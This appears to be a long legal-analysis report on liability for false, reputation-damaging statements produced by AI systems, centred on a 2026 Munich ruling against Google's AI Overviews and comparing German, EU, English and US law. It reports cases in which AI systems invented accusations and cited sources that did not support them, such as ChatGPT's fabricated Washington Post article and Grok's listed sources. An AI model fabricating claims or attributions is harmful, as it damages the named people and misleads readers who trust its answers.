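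BGH (2018) concerned ordinary search results. The claimants wanted Google to stop listing web pages that insulted them. The BGH held that Google could only be an indirect infringer because it hadn't adopted the insults as its own. Google had to act only after receiving specific notice of an obvious violation that it could recognise at first glance.

The BGH gave two practical reasons for this lenient standard. A search engine operator usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it can't easily establish the facts. An operator that feared liability would also tend to delete links whenever it was in doubt, and each deletion would hide a whole article instead of only the offending passage.

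### Why the Munich court treated the overviews as Google's statements

LG München I considered an overview different from both search results and search suggestions. The court first noted that Google's system had answered "yes" in its own words, arranged the material under headings found on none of the linked pages and, in the first overview, added advice. It attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the system and alone could influence its algorithms.

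The court gave even more weight to the claims that didn't appear in any source. It thought that if Google had shown only search results, the law firm's article would hardly have appeared, and certainly not as the leading source, because the article didn't mention the publishers.

Holding Google responsible because its system used its own words has much broader consequences than holding it responsible because the system invented a claim. The first argument would cover even a faithful summary of an article, while the second would cover the sentence about the councillor but perhaps not a fair paraphrase. For most of the claims, the judges didn't have to choose between the two arguments. Where customer reviews may have contained similar complaints, the judges held that Google had at least adopted the complaints by rewording them.

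Unlike in the 2018 case, Google could also check the text itself. It doesn't need to contact a web page's author to find out whether its own summary matches the page. This argument works well for the councillor, because comparing the answer with the newspaper's report would immediately expose the false claim of a conviction. It works less well if the newspaper was wrong, since the comparison would then find no error.

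LG München I also considered how much people need AI Overviews. In 2018 the BGH had protected search engines partly because nobody could make sensible use of the web without them. LG München I reasoned that links already make the web usable and that overviews are a convenience. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence.

This is the weakest of the court's reasons for calling Google a direct infringer, because whether people need a service has little to do with who wrote its text. Need is more relevant to how much checking a court can reasonably demand. The argument also fits Google better than a chatbot, which may not display ordinary search results below its answer.

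Google also argued that users could see the links and knew they had to verify AI-generated text. The court compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. German courts can hold a publisher liable for a false headline that makes complete sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that overviews would lose much of their value if users had to open every link. The comparison seems realistic, given Agarwal and Sen's finding that people click on fewer results when they see an overview.

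Finally, the judges reasoned that holding Google liable only for obvious violations would leave a gap in protection. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, because none of those sites had made the accusations, so nobody would be liable for a harmful fabrication that took some effort to disprove. This is probably the strongest argument for holding Google liable in such cases. It is much weaker when a linked article contains the accusation, because the victim can then sue whoever published it.

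| | Search results (BGH, 2018) | Autocomplete (BGH, 2013) | AI Overviews (Munich, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose content?** | The website authors' | Google's | Google's |
| **When must Google act?** | After notice of an obvious violation | After notice of a violation | Partly open, because the publishers had given notice |
| **Main reason** | Google can't assess millions of other people's pages | Advance checks would make a quick search aid too hard to run | Google can compare its text with the sources |

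The Munich court refused Google the hosting exemption for AI Overviews, and it also refused to apply the more lenient duties that the BGH had developed for search engines. The second refusal is the bigger change, since the BGH had already refused Google the hosting exemption for autocomplete in 2013. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* therefore somewhat overstates the change when it describes the judgment as dismantling a liability shield that Google had held since the early 2000s.

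### What Google must stop, and what the court refused

The court barred Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000.

Google argued that an order was unnecessary because its system no longer produced the text. But German courts generally presume that a violation may happen again unless the infringer promises to stop and to pay a penalty for any repetition. Google had made no such promise and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would generate the claims again. The court also refused to limit the order to Germany.

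Google had the burden of proving most of the damaging factual claims true. It submitted customer reviews that complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and unfriendly service. The court held that reviews by unknown users didn't establish the facts, and that Google hadn't shown that it or its AI had checked them.

The court treated the statement that the business was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. But the opinion depended largely on the false connection with the other firms. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm, rather than a person at Google, had formed the opinion. Oster and Busch expect courts to reason similarly, protecting generated text more strongly the more closely it reflects a human decision.

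The publishers lost on two points:

- **Working with a debt collector.** The court didn't consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement didn't mention it.
- **Selling subscriptions dubiously and collecting debts.** The court found this statement in neither overview and regarded it as a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

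The refusal on the second point is puzzling. The first overview, as reproduced in LG München I, ends by warning of a known scam that sells subscriptions "auf unseriöse Weise" (in a dubious way) and collects debts. Strictly speaking, that sentence describes the scam, not the company, but the court didn't give this as its reason.

### Must Google check before anyone complains?

A direct infringer can normally face an injunction even if no one notified it of the violation first. But LG München I raised the possibility that Google would have to check an overview only after someone reports a possible violation. It didn't have to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form. The court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, so once notified, Google must compare its text with the sources even if the mistake isn't apparent at first glance.

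Suppose an assistant gives the false answer about the councillor on Monday, the councillor reports it on Wednesday and the provider fixes it on Thursday. If the provider is liable from the moment the assistant gives the answer, the councillor can demand a binding promise not to repeat it and can usually recover the cost of a lawyer's letter. If liability starts only with the notice, the provider may owe the councillor nothing for Monday's answer, because it reacted within a day.

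Oster and Busch draw on the *Autocomplete* ruling for an analogy with the hosting exemption, and this analogy would lead to such a notice rule. They point out that the BGH could have demanded advance checks, because the EU's ban on general monitoring didn't cover Google's own content, but it gave Google only the same kind of duty as a host. They think providers are liable for generated answers under general law, but they qualify this view because the EU's Court of Justice might adopt the BGH's approach.

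However, a German court could adopt a notice rule for AI Overviews without extending the EU exemption in Article 6 of the DSA. The BGH derived its notice rule from German tort law, as a limit on what it could reasonably expect of Google. If the Court of Justice instead accepted an analogy to Article 6, its ruling would bind courts throughout the EU.

One of the BGH's reasons for leniency does not apply well to generated answers. Autocomplete produced harmful combinations because many users had searched for them, whereas a language model can invent an accusation that nobody has typed or published. The BGH's concern about workload still applies, because no company can have people read every answer before it appears. The Munich judges thought that control mechanisms could do some of the checking by comparing the text with its sources.

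A notice rule also works only if victims know what the assistant has told people. Autocomplete suggestions appear to many people who type the same name, so the person affected can find them easily. A chatbot's answer may appear only once, to one user, and the councillor might not hear about it until the resident repeated the accusation at a public meeting. Courts could require automatic checks for serious accusations against named people and keep the notice rule for less harmful mistakes.

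Notice could also affect damages, because German law generally requires fault for damages, though not for an injunction. The Munich publishers asked only for an injunction, so the court didn't decide whether Google had been negligent before they complained. The councillor could argue that a provider is negligent if it knows that its system mixes people up and takes no precautions. A provider that checks its answers automatically and corrects errors quickly would have a better defence.

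### How other German courts have ruled

| Court | Disputed output | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel, February 2024 | Automated company data on a business portal | Company's personality right | Portal directly liable |
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | AI Overview about a medical procedure | Competition law | Liability possible in principle, but the claim failed |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | Grok's statement about an organisation | Personality right | Injunction against xAI |
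| Munich, May 2026 | AI Overviews about two publishers | Company's personality right | Google directly liable, most of the injunction granted |
| Berlin, June 2026 | AI Overviews in a dispute over perfume trademarks | Trademark law | Court treated overviews as a search format |

The Kiel case shows that the principle is older than AI Overviews. A portal's software wrongly assigned a register notice to a company and announced that the company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The portal compared itself with a search engine that only tries to serve its users' interests. According to the passages Oster and Busch quote, the court replied that the portal had made its own statement and couldn't deny involvement in an automatic process that it had deliberately used to answer people's searches.

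In Hamburg, the campaign organisation Campact objected to a claim by Grok, xAI's chatbot, that taxpayers provided a substantial part of Campact's funding. Vetrugno describes the decision as applying personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The claim appeared publicly on X under Grok's own account, so the case was closer to ordinary publication than a private ChatGPT answer would be.

The Frankfurt claimants, an association of doctors, complained about an overview on penis-lengthening surgery. They argued under competition law that Google was abusing its market power by showing false medical information above their websites. The court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful on this ground, but didn't consider this one false when read as a whole. The outcome is compatible with the Munich ruling because the Frankfurt overview itself included the necessary context, whereas the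 Munich overviews contained accusations against the publishers with no sign that the connection was wrong.

The Berlin decision looks harder to reconcile with the Munich one. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that the Regional Court Berlin II ruled only days after the Munich court. The Berlin court treated AI Overviews as a way of presenting search results, while the Munich court treated them as Google's own content.

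Much of the difference probably comes from the type of legal claim. A trademark claim depends on whether a company uses a protected name in its own commercial communication, while a defamation claim depends on who made a false statement and whether it harms someone's reputation. In *Google France*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine doesn't use trademarks in this way merely by letting advertisers select them as keywords. Google could therefore be the author of an overview without using every brand name in it for its own commercial communication. The facts also differ, because the Munich publishers complained about accusations that no website had made.

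The law firm SKW Schwarz compared the Munich judgment with a second decision on AI output and found the same principle in both. If people understand the output as the provider's own statement, the provider is liable much as if it had written the text. The results can still differ, because courts may disagree about how people understand a particular output.

In the reputation cases in Kiel, Hamburg and Munich, the courts held the operator responsible for a false statement. Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging, which fairly describes these cases but is too strong for German law as a whole. The Frankfurt claim failed, the Berlin court started from a different view of the product, and the Hamm ruling, which is now open to appeal, concerned unfair competition.

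In a 2025 copyright case against OpenAI, another chamber of the Munich court had considered whether users are responsible for unlawful outputs. According to the headnotes published by the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025), responsibility can pass to a user who provokes such an output, but a simple prompt isn't enough. If courts apply the same idea to defamation, a provider couldn't blame the resident for asking how the councillor's case ended. Google would have found it especially hard to blame users in the publishers' case, because its own autocomplete had suggested the word "scam".

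### Google's appeal and the limits of the judgment

Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal the German ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), citing Reuters, says Google considers the decision wrong and maintains that most overviews are accurate. A low error rate may help Google show that it took reasonable care, but it is no defence to an injunction against a particular false statement.

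No appeal ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026. A decision by the Higher Regional Court in Munich would carry more weight than the current judgment, but these proceedings can't reach the BGH because German law allows no further appeal on interim relief. One side would first have to bring full proceedings. The BGH may therefore consider generated answers sooner in the Hamm case.

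The judgment's findings are also provisional. In interim proceedings the parties only have to make their facts credible, for example with a sworn statement, and the court doesn't hear full evidence. Other courts are free to disagree with the judgment.

The case didn't concern news either. The overviews answered a consumer's question about two companies, so the court didn't have to weigh the public's interest in fast reports on a trial or an election. A court might give that interest some weight if an assistant expressed a harsh but defensible opinion about a politician. It would be much less likely to do so if the assistant falsely reported that someone had been convicted, because German law rarely protects untrue factual claims that damage a reputation.

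One of the closest parallels outside Germany is a complaint about ChatGPT that the privacy organisation noyb made to Norway's data-protection authority in March 2025. The chatbot had falsely told a Norwegian man that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and had mixed this with correct details about his family and home town. The complaint relied on the GDPR's accuracy requirement, which the councillor could also invoke.

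### What the councillor could claim

In Germany the councillor would have a strong case for an injunction. The sentence "the court convicted the councillor of fraud" is a seriously damaging factual claim, so the provider would have to show that it is true, but the provider's own sources would contradict it. Neither article contains the accusation, so the Munich court's reasoning about invented claims and the gap in protection would apply directly.

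The councillor should promptly report the answer to the provider, ideally both by letter and through the provider's form. He or she should include the newspaper article about the acquittal and point out that the convicted contractor is a different person. The Munich publishers' experience suggests that a letter alone may not reach anyone who can correct the answer.

A good notice would probably be enough even if a court applied the lenient 2018 standard. The BGH's examples of violations that a search engine should recognise at first glance included an obvious confusion of two people. The concern about hiding lawful content is also weaker here, because both newspaper articles remain available through ordinary links if Google removes the false sentence or switches off the overview for that search.

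If the provider changes the answer but refuses to sign a binding undertaking, the councillor can still ask for an injunction. German courts generally apply such orders to rewordings with the same essential meaning, so the provider couldn't comply by replacing "convicted" with "found guilty". This matters more for an assistant than for a newspaper, because an assistant may word the same claim differently each time.

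Damages are less certain. The councillor would have to prove fault and, to be compensated for the injury to reputation itself, would also have to show that the violation was serious. An answer seen by one resident might not be serious enough, but an overview shown to hundreds of voters before an election could be.

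## Does it matter whether the error came from the article or the assistant?

The Munich publishers could sue only Google, because no website had made the accusations in the overviews. But if the local newspaper wrongly reports that the court convicted the councillor and an assistant repeats the mistake, the councillor can sue the newspaper as well as the provider, and the provider can argue that it relied on a press report.

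The table varies the example to separate five kinds of error. It assumes that the answer counts as the provider's own content.

| Kind of error | What the newspapers reported | What the assistant answers | Whom the councillor can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithful repetition** | The court convicted the councillor (false) | The court convicted the councillor | The newspaper and probably the provider |
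| **Distortion** | Prosecutors asked the court to convict the councillor | The court convicted the councillor | The provider |
| **Merger** | The court cleared the councillor; a court convicted a contractor with the same surname | The court convicted the councillor | The provider |
| **False attribution** | The court cleared the councillor | According to the local newspaper, the court convicted the councillor | The provider, which the newspaper may also sue |
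| **Outdated or one-sided account** | Last year, prosecutors charged the councillor; last week, the court cleared the councillor | The councillor is facing trial for fraud | Usually only the provider |

The kinds can overlap. An assistant that merges the two trials may also attribute the result to the newspaper.

### When the newspaper was wrong

English courts apply a repetition rule, which treats a person who repeats a defamatory allegation like the person who first made it. To defend the answer as true, the provider would have to prove that the court convicted the councillor, not just that the newspaper reported it, so adding "according to the local newspaper" wouldn't help much. The law firm Werksmans describes the same rule in South African law and applies it to users who republish what an AI told them. German law also covers people who spread a claim as well as those who make it, and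 the Munich order forbids Google to do either.

Australian defamation law may treat a provider more leniently if its assistant only repeats someone else's words. Clayton Utz's *It's not a lie, says generative AI* suggests that a provider risks being a primary publisher if its model invented or rewrote the text. If the model only repeated it, the provider might claim innocent dissemination, a defence for distributors who neither knew nor should have known that the material was defamatory. But assistants rewrite most of what they use, so the defence would mainly help with quotations.

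German law has two rules for people who rely on the press. One lets newspapers print a recognised news agency's report without researching the story again, unless they have reason to doubt it. Hoene explains in a handbook on press law that agencies owe the same duty of care as the newspapers that use their reports. An assistant's provider could argue that the local newspaper owed this duty too, so the assistant could rely on its report. This argument is reasonable if the assistant closely summarized one reputable article. It is weaker if the assistant also retrieved a report of the acquittal and ignored it, because an editor who saw both would have had reason to doubt the first.

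The other rule is the lay speaker's privilege, which comes from *Critical shareholder -decision (Bayer Pharmaceutical Case)* (1991), a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). The court held that people who make a damaging claim about matters outside their own experience may support it with press reports that nobody has refuted. Otherwise, ordinary people could hardly discuss the news. If the resident read the false report and repeated it at a public meeting, the privilege would probably apply.

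The provider would have much more trouble claiming the privilege, which protects individuals who join a public debate, because it is a company that answers questions for millions of people. Courts also apply the privilege narrowly, and the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg has refused it to a member of parliament. Even if a court extended it to assistants, the provider would lose it once the newspaper's report had been publicly refuted, including when the provider's index still contained the old version.

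The resident's protection depends on where the error arose. If the assistant merged two trials into one and the resident repeated the result, no press report would support the claim. To protect the resident, a court would have to treat the assistant's answer as equivalent to a press report, which is hard to justify when no journalist checked it.

### When the assistant made the error

The rules on relying on the press don't help a provider whose assistant changed the story. Its best defence is usually that the distortion was harmless. Flascher (2023) notes that the English defence of truth requires only that the "sting" of the statement be substantially true. Getting the date of a real conviction wrong is therefore probably not defamatory, but turning a prosecutor's request into a verdict is. Shortening a text doesn't always create liability either. In September 2025 the Higher Regional Court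 in Cologne rejected liability for a Google preview text that was shortened in the way readers would expect.

An assistant can introduce a false claim even when it summarises a single text. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's summarisation model on 900 ambiguous social scenarios and found that in 15% of them it added an association that wasn't in the text. In another test, with 70,000 ambiguous workplace scenarios, 77% of the summaries assigned a pronoun to one of the possible people. In the same way, a summary could turn a court report that leaves it unclear who "he" is into a definite accusation.

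**Mergers** are a particular risk for people whose names often appear in text about crimes. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) describes how Microsoft's Copilot presented the German journalist Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered as a court reporter. His reports were accurate, so he had no reason to sue the newspapers that published them.

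A news outlet may repeat an assistant's error. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, imagines a reporter who asks an AI about a college football player and publishes the answer without checking it. The answer mentions an arrest, but the person arrested was a different player with the same name. The player the reporter asked about could sue the newspaper, whether or not the AI company was also liable. Journalists can rely on a news agency partly because it has its own duty to check its reports, but an AI provider may have no such duty.

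A false attribution makes an accusation more believable and can also harm the outlet. ChatGPT claimed that the US law professor Jonathan Turley had been accused of sexual harassment, and cited a 2018 Washington Post article that never existed. Grok made a false claim about Campact's funding in a post that listed the German television news programme Tagesschau and parliamentary reports as sources. Listing these sources didn't help xAI, which submitted nothing to support the claim, according to LG Hamburg (2025).

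Oster and Busch regard an invented quotation as an untrue factual claim, which the German constitution doesn't protect as free expression. The provider therefore can't defend it by arguing that AI summaries in general deserve that protection.

With an **outdated account**, the newspaper did nothing wrong, and it can usually keep last year's report in its archive. The statement "The councillor is facing trial" is now false, so the provider would be in much the same position as with any other false claim. An answer that mentions only that prosecutors charged the councillor last year is a harder case, because it is true but leaves out the acquittal.

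German courts can prohibit a factual claim made "between the lines", but according to LG München I, only if readers are compelled to draw that conclusion. The resident's question could determine whether the assistant's answer meets this test. Someone who asks how a case ended and reads only about the charges will very likely conclude that the court hasn't cleared the councillor. Someone who reads the same sentence in a newspaper's chronology of the case might not.

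### Defences that depend on editorial care

In England, a newspaper sued over a false story has a defence under section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 if it reasonably believed that publishing the story was in the public interest. Flascher thinks people who repeat an AI's false statement might also be able to use this defence, depending partly on how much they checked beforehand. A provider has a more basic problem, because nobody at the company knew about the sentence on the councillor and so nobody there had any belief about publishing it.

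The UK Human Rights Blog argues that the defences of truth, honest opinion and public interest are unlikely to work for fabricated AI output, because an AI can't prove a subjective belief. This is a good reason to doubt the public-interest defence, but it doesn't fully address the other two. The truth defence doesn't depend on belief, and fails because the statement is false. Honest opinion depends first on whether an honest person could have held the opinion on the known facts. The claimant can then defeat the defence by showing that the defendant didn't hold the opinion, which would probably be easy if no human at the company had formed one.

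German law has a similar difficulty. Journalists may report an unproven suspicion if they have a minimum of evidence, don't prejudge the case and normally ask the person concerned for comment, but assistants don't contact that person before they answer.

The provider could point to general precautions, such as the automatic checks that might help it defend a negligence claim. But these precautions show only that the system usually works, whereas a journalist's notes show why the newspaper thought a specific allegation was worth publishing. An English court would have to read section 4 very broadly to treat general precautions as a belief about one particular sentence.

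Defences that depend mainly on the text suit an assistant better. English law protects fair and accurate reports of public court proceedings. If an assistant accurately summarised what a prosecutor told the court, the provider could try to use this protection without showing that anyone had checked the allegations. The protection would not cover the false verdict, because that report is inaccurate.

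**Neutral reportage** falls somewhere in between. Suppose a political rival accuses the councillor of fraud and the councillor denies it. Under section 4, a court must disregard a publisher's failure to verify the accusation if its account of the dispute was accurate and impartial. An assistant can write such an account, but the provider would still have to reasonably believe that publishing it was in the public interest. The provider would also lose its claim to impartiality if the answer began with "Yes", as both Munich overviews did.

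### Do links and warnings change the meaning?

Defamation depends on what a statement means to a reasonable reader, so a provider may argue that readers don't take AI answers as fact. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) notes that the US court in that case gave significant weight to ChatGPT's warnings and the user's familiarity with its limits. LG Hamburg came to the opposite conclusion about Grok, seeing no reason to think that users of X would discount a statement just because an AI wrote it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so the court expected users to give them particular weight.

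The two courts were considering different readers. The US case concerned one journalist who knew the tool's weaknesses, while in the other case Grok had posted its claim publicly. The councillor's case would depend partly on whether the resident regularly used the assistant and had seen it make mistakes.

Werksmans argues that a warning could at most affect the relationship between the AI company and its user, and can't bind the person defamed. This argument is convincing if the company treats its warning as a waiver of liability. But a warning could still change how the user understands the sentence, even though the councillor never agreed to it.

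The wording of the warning should therefore matter. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to true and false answers, so it gives the resident no particular reason to doubt the conviction. A newspaper couldn't avoid liability by printing a similar notice on every page. If the assistant instead wrote that one report mentions a conviction but may concern someone else with the same surname, it would no longer be claiming that the court convicted the councillor. LG München I observed that the overviews contained no hint that their content might be unreliable, so a specific warning in the text might have led to a different result.

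Links raise a similar question, and English law may favour providers more than the German rule on false headlines does. English courts normally read a publication as a whole, and in *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995) the House of Lords refused to let claimants rely on people who had read only the headlines. A provider could argue that the linked report of the acquittal is part of the same publication as the answer. But the resident has to leave the answer to read the report, and an English court would first have to decide whether an ordinary reader would follow the link. Agarwal and Sen's finding that few clicks go to links inside overviews suggests that many wouldn't.

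If the newspaper was wrong, a link to the article makes the provider's position worse, because a careful reader who opens it will find the same false claim and take it as confirmation.

Tedone expects warnings to become less persuasive as people trust AI more. If that is right, a provider whose assistant rarely makes mistakes will find it harder to argue that readers should have doubted its remaining mistakes.

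### When the false words appear under an outlet's name

In December 2024 Apple launched an iPhone feature in the UK that summarised notifications. Within days, a summary under BBC News's name read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom US police had arrested over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple and noted that the same notification summarised two other stories accurately. In November, a summary of New York Times alerts had read "Netanyahu arrested", but the newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest.

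More errors followed in January. According to 9to5Mac, one summary said the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship when he had not yet played the final, and another told BBC Sport users that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple first promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. After further criticism, it switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported.

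Apple restored notification summaries for news apps later in 2025. People who switch them on see a red warning that summarisation "may change the meaning of original headlines", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Each summary is also labelled "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports noticing no errors since the return, but it reflects only one person's experience. The label helps the BBC more than it would have helped Nadal, because readers can see that Apple wrote the summary but may still believe it.

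An outlet has several possible claims if an assistant puts words in its mouth:

- **Reputation.** In 1980, in a case brought by the writer Heinrich Böll, the BVerfG held that false quotations can violate the personality right. A newspaper could probably rely on the companies' version of this right to seek an injunction against an invented report that damages its standing. In England, a company that trades for profit must show serious financial loss, which would be difficult after a single alert.
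- **Passing off.** In English law, a business can sue if someone misrepresents goods or services as coming from it and so damages its goodwill. Apple's alerts fit this claim better than a chatbot's "according to the BBC", because they looked like notifications from the outlet's own app. The new label makes the claim harder.
- **Trademark.** This claim looks weaker. In the Berlin perfume case, users understood that Google was running a search engine and didn't sell perfume, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). They would presumably also understand that an assistant was naming the BBC as a source. But the Berlin court also relied on the fact that each statement had a link to a matching search result, and an invented BBC report has none.

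The outlet may struggle to prove its loss. ASIS International reports a BBC finding that people of all ages hold the source cited in an AI summary at least partly responsible for the summary's errors. This supports the claim that false attributions damage trust, but it doesn't show how much money or how many readers an outlet lost because of one. Complaints and public pressure worked for the BBC in about a month.

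### What should a court order forbid?

German orders usually cover rewordings with the same meaning, but a court must still decide how broad its order should be. Before LG München I, Google objected that the publishers' application was too vague because it didn't specify the search terms or the underlying information. The court considered the reproduced overviews precise enough to identify the forbidden statements. LG Hamburg tied its order to underlined passages in one post by Grok. That post had a public web address, but a claimant who objects to a private answer needs a copy from the person who received it.

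An order against any mention of the councillor in connection with crime would be too broad, because it would block correct answers about the acquittal. It could also suppress a true report if a court later convicted the councillor of something else. The best order would cover only the claim that the court in this case convicted the councillor of fraud.

To comply, the provider could block all questions containing the councillor's surname, which would be easy but would also hide accurate news about the contractor. It could instead check draft answers for the forbidden claim, which would preserve more information but could miss an unusual wording. A court could leave this choice to the provider, as long as the false claim doesn't reappear.

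If the newspaper made the original error, the councillor should also ask it for a correction. An assistant that searches the web may then find the corrected article, but a model that learned the false claim in training could still repeat it. With the other four kinds of error, the newspaper has nothing to correct because its article was accurate.

German law also gives people a right to have a newspaper or journalistic website publish their reply, giving their own version of the facts. A provider whose service doesn't count as journalism probably doesn't have to publish one. A reply would be of limited use anyway, since the next user might see a completely different answer. The councillor would benefit more from a correction sent to the people who saw the false answer. A chatbot provider that stores conversations could add a notice to the resident's chat, but this would be harder for an AI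 Overview shown to people who weren't logged in.

### Correction under data-protection law

The GDPR offers some support for such notices. It gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected (Article 16) and, in certain cases, erased (Article 17). Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient of the data about the correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The resident could count as a recipient.

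The Norwegian complaint about ChatGPT's false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen would test part of this idea. On Holmen's behalf, noyb (2025) asked the data-protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust the model. It also asked for temporary limits on the use of his data, notice to everyone who had received the answer, and a fine.

The GDPR's accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step" rather than perfection. So noyb goes too far when it treats OpenAI's statement in its terms that output may not always be accurate as an admission that the model can't comply. Its better argument, made by a noyb lawyer in a statement carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, is that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may not be true. Nothing in the accuracy principle lets a company warn users about errors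 instead of correcting them.

The evidence is incomplete. Holmen had asked other questions in the same chat, including one about his brother, and noyb published only the screenshot with the accusation. *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that The Decoder's own tests didn't reproduce the answer. noyb said it could be reproduced in other accounts but hadn't shared evidence of this.

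**What can the provider correct?** In an earlier noyb case, a public figure complained that ChatGPT kept getting their birthday wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the data (The Star, *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, 2024) but could block certain prompts (heise online, *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*). The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns another person, who wanted to know what data OpenAI had used for training. OpenAI said that its training data isn't indexed by person, so it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but couldn't find everything about a person.

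These limits mainly concern answers from memory. If an assistant retrieves two articles and merges them, the provider can inspect both and correct the result without finding anything in the training data. Retrieval can also replace a false answer from memory. According to heise online, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's web access. The original conversation was still available when noyb filed the complaint.

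In late November 2026, noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending, and the last entry in its record of the case was from June 2025. By then, the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. noyb had tried to avoid this by naming OpenAI's US company and arguing that the Irish office mainly handled sales. The birthday complaint also ended up in Ireland, where it reached a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

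Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, partly for training without a legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), it had been the only final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period. The article also points out that Italy's temporary ban in 2023 quickly led OpenAI to add a privacy notice and a training opt-out, so regulators can achieve something without a lasting fine. The councillor, who needs one sentence corrected soon, would probably do better to sue in a civil court, which the GDPR also allows.

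A provider could argue that an assistant's answers to questions about the news count as journalism. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to make exceptions for journalism where they are necessary for free expression. The CJEU interprets journalism broadly to include disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, and doesn't limit it to media companies.

But in *Google Spain* (2014), the CJEU said that a search engine's processing of personal data did not appear to qualify for the journalism exception, even where the linked newspaper's did. An assistant's private answer to one resident also looks less like disclosure to the public than an article does, and no editor decides that the public should know about the councillor. If the exception doesn't apply to the assistant, a newspaper may be able to keep last year's accurate report of the charges in its archive while the assistant's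 provider has to stop presenting those charges as current.

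## How do courts in the United States and other common-law countries treat generated falsehoods?

In the United States the councillor couldn't rely on the GDPR and would have to sue mainly under state defamation law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 could block the claim because it protects online services from liability for other people's content. The First Amendment also makes it hard for public officials to win damages for false statements about them. In the AI cases so far, claimants have had more trouble proving fault and harm than overcoming Section 230.

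### Section 230 and text that the service wrote

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A service that helps create a statement is therefore a content provider itself and has no immunity for that statement. Where the immunity applies, it is stronger than the EU exemption for hosts because it doesn't end when someone reports the content.

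Every website shapes its users' posts to some extent, so courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In *Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court refused immunity to a flat-sharing website for requiring users to answer questions about their sex and any children they had, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The website kept its immunity for what users wrote in an open comment box.

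A federal judge in California applied this test to generated text in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that fraudsters had used Meta's AI tools to write and illustrate advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. Meta argued that its tools were neutral. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, reports the judge's answer that Section 230 lets a service structure users' information but not "create the information itself". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the claimants said that scammers had used their likenesses in false endorsements of investments, but blamed Meta only for spreading the advertisements through its algorithms. The *Bouck* investors still lost in June, because federal securities law barred their state-law claims.

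*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests a broad reading of *Bouck*, under which Section 230 may cover text that a model copies word for word but not new text. On that reading, if an assistant quoted a newspaper's false report that the court convicted the councillor, the provider would be immune even after the councillor complained, and the councillor could sue only the newspaper.

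Suppose the assistant paraphrases the same false report and writes that judges found the councillor guilty. The wording is the model's, but everything defamatory in it came from the newspaper. Under the broad reading of *Bouck*, the provider would not have immunity. Under the material-contribution test, it has a reasonable argument for immunity, since rewording a false claim doesn't make it more false. *Bouck* doesn't settle the question, because the investors there alleged that some of the false statements originated with Meta's tool.

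The provider's position is weak on either reading if the assistant merges two accurate reports into a false claim. Neither newspaper said that the court convicted the councillor, so nobody else provided the unlawful part. The same applies if the assistant attributes an accurate quotation to the wrong person.

Courts also disagree about whether Section 230 protects the choice of what to show. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) contrasts *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court let claims over TikTok's recommendations go ahead, with *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), in which a New York court treated recommendation algorithms as protected editorial functions. An assistant that picks three articles out of dozens could raise the same dispute even if it only quotes them.

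### Should the immunity cover AI answers?

The main policy argument for immunity is that lawsuits would hold back a useful technology. ITIF, a Washington think tank, made this argument in *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), which urged Congress to expand Section 230 to AI-generated content. ITIF's call for an expansion suggests that it doubted the existing text was enough.

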